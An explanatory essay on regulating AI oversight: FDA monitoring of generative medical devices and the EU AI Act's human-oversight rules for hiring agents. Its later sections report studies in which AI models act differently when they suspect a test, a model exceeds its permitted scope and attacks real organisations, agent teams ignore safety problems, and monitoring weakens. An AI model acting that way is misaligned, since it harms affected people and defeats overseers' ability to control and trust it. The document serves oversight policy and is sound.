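The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their devices, with periodic tests or continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It points out that many rural hospitals lack the staff to do this work, and that hospitals have trouble finding faults in models whose workings they can't see. The American College of Surgeons also thinks vendors should be responsible. Patients asked to be told when AI influences their care and when a model changes. Andrea Downing, who leads a patient rights group, wants evaluations to count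 the extra visits, tests and distress that follow an error.

The hospitals have the better argument about who should pay and who should be responsible, since manufacturers know their products and can fix them for everyone. But manufacturers don't have the biopsy results, so hospitals will have to supply confirmed outcomes whoever does the analysis. The FDA could require manufacturers to make this easy and pay for it.

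The FDA came closer to the hospitals' position in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to MedTech Dive, the paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, although hospitals, clinicians and others may have a role. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments.

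Generative devices are harder to monitor because they may produce a whole report, while older software gives a yes or no. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, from Cognita and Aidoc, that draft reports on chest X-rays for radiologists to review. Sensitivity and specificity don't capture errors such as a report that correctly identifies pneumonia but lists the wrong lung. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists methods the FDA is considering, including periodically repeating standard tests and having clinicians review a sample of outputs.

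Many of these devices also depend on another company's general-purpose model. If that company updates its model, the device can change without any action by its manufacturer, and a change control plan is of little use if the manufacturer doesn't know about the change. Covington reports that the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates. The FDA still expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device.

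The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for stronger monitoring. Patients could get useful devices sooner, and evidence from real hospitals can be better than evidence from stored images. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected patients. In the mammogram example, software whose sensitivity has fallen to 80% will have missed about 14 cancers by the time the hospital has collected its 69, compared with seven at its declared sensitivity. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past and may need new legal powers to enforce monitoring.

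The FDA aims to issue draft guidance on generative AI by the autumn of 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). By then it also wants to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, which has been in draft since January 2025.

In the meantime it has hired ECRI to measure performance independently. Under a contract announced on 3 December 2026, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from AI devices in American hospitals, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices in its laboratory. This could provide the pooled data that small hospitals need. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, the full results won't be available before spring 2028. The hospitals will also be volunteers, which probably monitor their software better than most.

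Schabacker thinks hospitals should decide before installing a device how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to act on it. He also doubts that a required human review offers much protection if a radiologist only glances at the image, and wants hospitals to audit whether reviewers catch serious errors. A hospital could do this by planting errors and checking how many the reviewers find. It also needs to name the people who can override a result, stop using the device across a department and decide when it is safe to use again, so that a radiologist who notices on a weekend that the software is missing obvious cancers knows right away who can turn it off.

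## AI agents that act with little supervision

Most of the systems described so far give a person something to read, such as a ranking or an alert, and the person then acts. An AI agent can itself take actions, such as sending messages, changing files or booking meetings. It works towards a goal in many steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a simpler system, with clear boundaries when it goes on sale, fairly stable risks, and an obvious division of responsibility between the companies involved.

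Suppose an employer replaces its CV-ranking tool with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants for missing details, decides whom to interview, schedules the interviews and rejects everyone else. The agent is high-risk because it selects applicants instead of only scheduling their interviews.

If the agent takes ten actions for each of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who spends 30 seconds approving each action will need about 83 hours. Mistakes also accumulate. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy per action even though the agent makes at least one mistake with almost one applicant in ten.

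A recruiter who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time may not notice a mistake the agent made in an earlier step. For example, an applicant writes that she can't work nights until March, and the agent records only that she can't work nights. Two steps later, it drafts a rejection because the job involves night shifts. The reason looks valid, so the recruiter approves the rejection.

### Article 14(4) applied to a hiring agent

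Article 14(4) lists five abilities that overseers must have, beginning with understanding the system and monitoring it for anomalies. A provider can list the known faults of a ranking tool, but it can't list everything an agent might do when the agent chooses its own steps. The provider can make the agent easier to understand by restricting what it can do, for example by letting it only read applications, send email from one address and write to one calendar. The recruiter could then monitor a few figures, such as emails per applicant and rejections per day, and could easily spot a problem such as six emails to the same person in one afternoon.

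Overseers must remain aware of automation bias, which is harder to resist when a recruiter relies on an AI agent's summary of its work. A summary such as "Contacted 40 applicants, 12 unavailable" would not show that the agent had misread three of the 12 replies. The recruiter would have to open some of the original messages to find out.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output. The Act's definition of an AI system includes content and decisions among its outputs, so the agent's emails and bookings count as outputs, along with its scores. The label "Unavailable" could mean that an applicant turned down the shift or that she didn't reply within a day. A recruiter can quickly tell which if the screen links the label to the message it is based on.

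The power to disregard, override or reverse an output changes most. A recruiter can disregard a ranking by not using it, but once an agent has acted, such as by sending a rejection that the applicant has read, the recruiter can only reverse the action. A sensible provider would therefore sort the agent's actions by how easily people can undo them. For example, the agent could request a missing certificate on its own, while rejections would wait in a queue for two working days. Overrides must also last, so if the recruiter reinstates an applicant, the agent shouldn't reject her again after rereading the same file.

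Finally, an overseer must be able to halt the system safely. Switching off a ranking tool leaves only unprocessed applications, but switching off an agent might leave 300 people with invitations, 200 still waiting for theirs and 40 emails unanswered. A safe halt would stop new messages, keep existing bookings and give the recruiter a list of everyone still waiting. The provider should test this in the middle of a busy day, because a button that only closes a window could leave the agent running on a server.

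### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. They also gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The published totals imply these results:

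| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

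Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because users who approve fewer requests can leave its agent running for longer. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, which gave them less reason to be careful. The article doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands. Still, catching one in seven clearly dangerous commands is a poor result for approval as a safeguard, and the fall to one in 20 suggests that asking for approval more often makes it less effective.

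Experienced users rely less on approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that these users let the agent work for longer but interrupt it more. According to Blockchain News, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who have reached 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%.

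Users seem to be moving from approving each action to watching the agent work, which Baum and Laux would welcome. But people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a repost of the study, also notes that Claude Code's default settings then required approval for each action, so some of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. Users also sometimes interrupt because they changed their minds, not because they caught a mistake.

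A recruiter may take longer than a programmer to learn when to interrupt an agent. Programmers can often run the agent's code and see within minutes whether it works, but recruiters rarely find out that the agent rejected a good applicant.

### Alternatives to approving every action

An employer can set limits before the agent starts, receive alerts while it works, review a sample afterwards, or have another AI system monitor it. The draft European standard on human oversight has similar categories. Each measure would give a regulator different evidence.

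| Measure | Example in hiring | Evidence for a regulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Every rejection waits two days | The settings, and tests showing that they hold | Mistakes within the limits |
| Alerts | The recruiter gets a message when an applicant complains | Response times, and results from planted complaints | Problems that nobody anticipated |
| Sampling afterwards | The recruiter rereads 200 complete cases each quarter | An error rate with a margin of uncertainty | Rare mistakes, and delay |
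| Automated monitoring | A second model checks every email before it goes out | Shares of planted errors caught and of harmless emails blocked | Mistakes that both models make |

Limits on what an agent can do give the clearest evidence, because a regulator can test them without judging how attentive anyone was. But they take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, isolating an agent from the tools it could misuse is safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability.

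Sampling works well for finding common mistakes. If the agent mishandles 5% of applicants, a sample of 200 cases should contain about ten of them. But if it sends one applicant in 1,000 another person's medical details, the same sample has only an 18% chance of including a case. To prevent such rare mistakes, the employer needs to limit what the agent can do, such as by denying it access to medical records.

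Automated monitoring can cover every action an AI agent takes. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains that such monitoring can trigger safeguards or a human review. The institute also warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers know little about their limits.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. A provider that tested its monitor on last year's model therefore can't assume the result holds for this year's. A regulator should ask which model the provider tested its monitor on and require a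 new test when the model changes.

An automated monitor also doesn't replace the human overseers that Article 14 requires. If it sends doubtful emails to a recruiter who has no time to read them, the employer has very little human oversight, even if the monitor is good at detecting problems.

### What a log can prove

Even when an agent produces enormous logs, an investigator may not be able to tell from them whether anyone could have stopped it. Suppose an entry records that the agent rejected applicant 417 at 09:14 and that its permissions allowed this. The entry would be the same whether the rejection had waited two days in a queue where a recruiter with the authority to cancel it could see it, or the agent had written and sent it within a second while the only recruiter was on holiday.

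*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues more generally that a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about an event only if the answer depends on something in the record. For a legal question, the record needs to contain the event's legal category and how the event relates to other relevant facts. Here, the log would have to identify the email as a rejection, name the recruiter who had the power to cancel it, and give the times when it appeared on the recruiter's screen and when it was sent. Protecting the log against tampering would not supply any of these facts if they were missing.

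Janssen accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12. The argument for a fuller log is based on Article 14, since a provider that claims people could oversee its agent needs evidence of this. The Act lists what logs must contain for facial recognition, but not for hiring.

The fuller log is necessary for this purpose but not sufficient, because an employer could enter the name of a recruiter who never looked at the queue, or who had an hour to check 400 rejections. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of records and compare how many questions they can answer, but there are no results yet. Meanwhile, a regulator could put an invented rejection in the queue and see whether the recruiter cancels it in time.

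### Models that suspect a test

A change of workplace can be enough to make an agent behave differently from how it did in tests, so that the test results no longer predict its behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. Claude lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried it, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

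A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently as a result. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the UK institute's December findings, describes one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. When Anthropic released the model in November, it acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

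The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own audit. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct a test result without knowing whether it is too good or too bad.

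OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. An employer could therefore use such tests to choose between two agents, but should be more sceptical of a declared rate of misconduct, such as one improper email in 10,000.

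A model can also mistake reality for a test. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK institute, an earlier model, Mythos 5, had internet access and acted outside the permitted scope. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

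Test awareness probably affects the hiring agent's conduct more than its accuracy. There is no obvious reason why suspecting a test would change how well the agent reads a two-column CV, but it might change whether the agent stays within its permissions or admits that it sent the wrong email. A provider can measure how well the agent reads CVs before release in the usual way, but it needs much more evidence from real use to assess conduct. That makes the monitoring required by Article 72 more important for agents than for ranking tools. However, OpenAI warns that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear.

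### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies can also divide a job among several agents. Suppose one agent screens applicants, another schedules interviews and a third writes emails. The scheduling agent offers only 7 a.m. slots, because those are free, and the email agent rejects anyone who doesn't accept a slot within a day. Many parents of young children are turned away as a result, even though each agent did its job.

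In one task from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the goals so that no program could meet both. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

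The agent teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's average sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases caught) was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a provider can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

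Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

On the sepsis task, having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for making the whole system safe and had the authority to change anyone's work.

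The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, but choosing a cheaper program that misses more cases is also a way to trade off the two stated goals. The tasks were artificial, and every model came from one company. Still, the result resembles the hiring example from the Dagstuhl seminar, in which two human overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An employer with a team of agents should make one agent responsible for checking the combined result and give one person the authority to stop them all. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people, so the agent that checks the result can't be the overseer.

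### Whether the Act can stretch to agents

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance, although robustness is the best of the three.

The Act can also be read more generously. Its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy", and Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. None of the five abilities requires a person to approve every action. A hiring agent with narrow permissions, a two-day hold on rejections and a recruiter who has time to review them during the hold could plausibly satisfy all five.

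But this reading assumes that somebody controls what the agent can do, and often the employer does not. It can't inspect the underlying model and may not know when the model's developer changes it. If the employer connects agents from three companies, no provider can describe how the combination will behave, even if each can describe its own product accurately. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that duties based on what providers disclose do not solve it.

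Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 may not apply to the product. If a recruiter asks a general office agent to fill warehouse vacancies, the employer could take on a provider's duties with almost no means of meeting them, as with a general chatbot.

The generous reading seems right for an agent built for hiring, because its provider can decide in advance which actions the agent may take and which must wait for human approval. The reading is much less convincing for a general agent with access to the web, email and payments. A provider that can't say what such an agent might do with a job application can't show that a recruiter could oversee it effectively. The provider would then have to restrict the agent or stop offering it for hiring, and a regulator could insist on this under the Act's existing wording.
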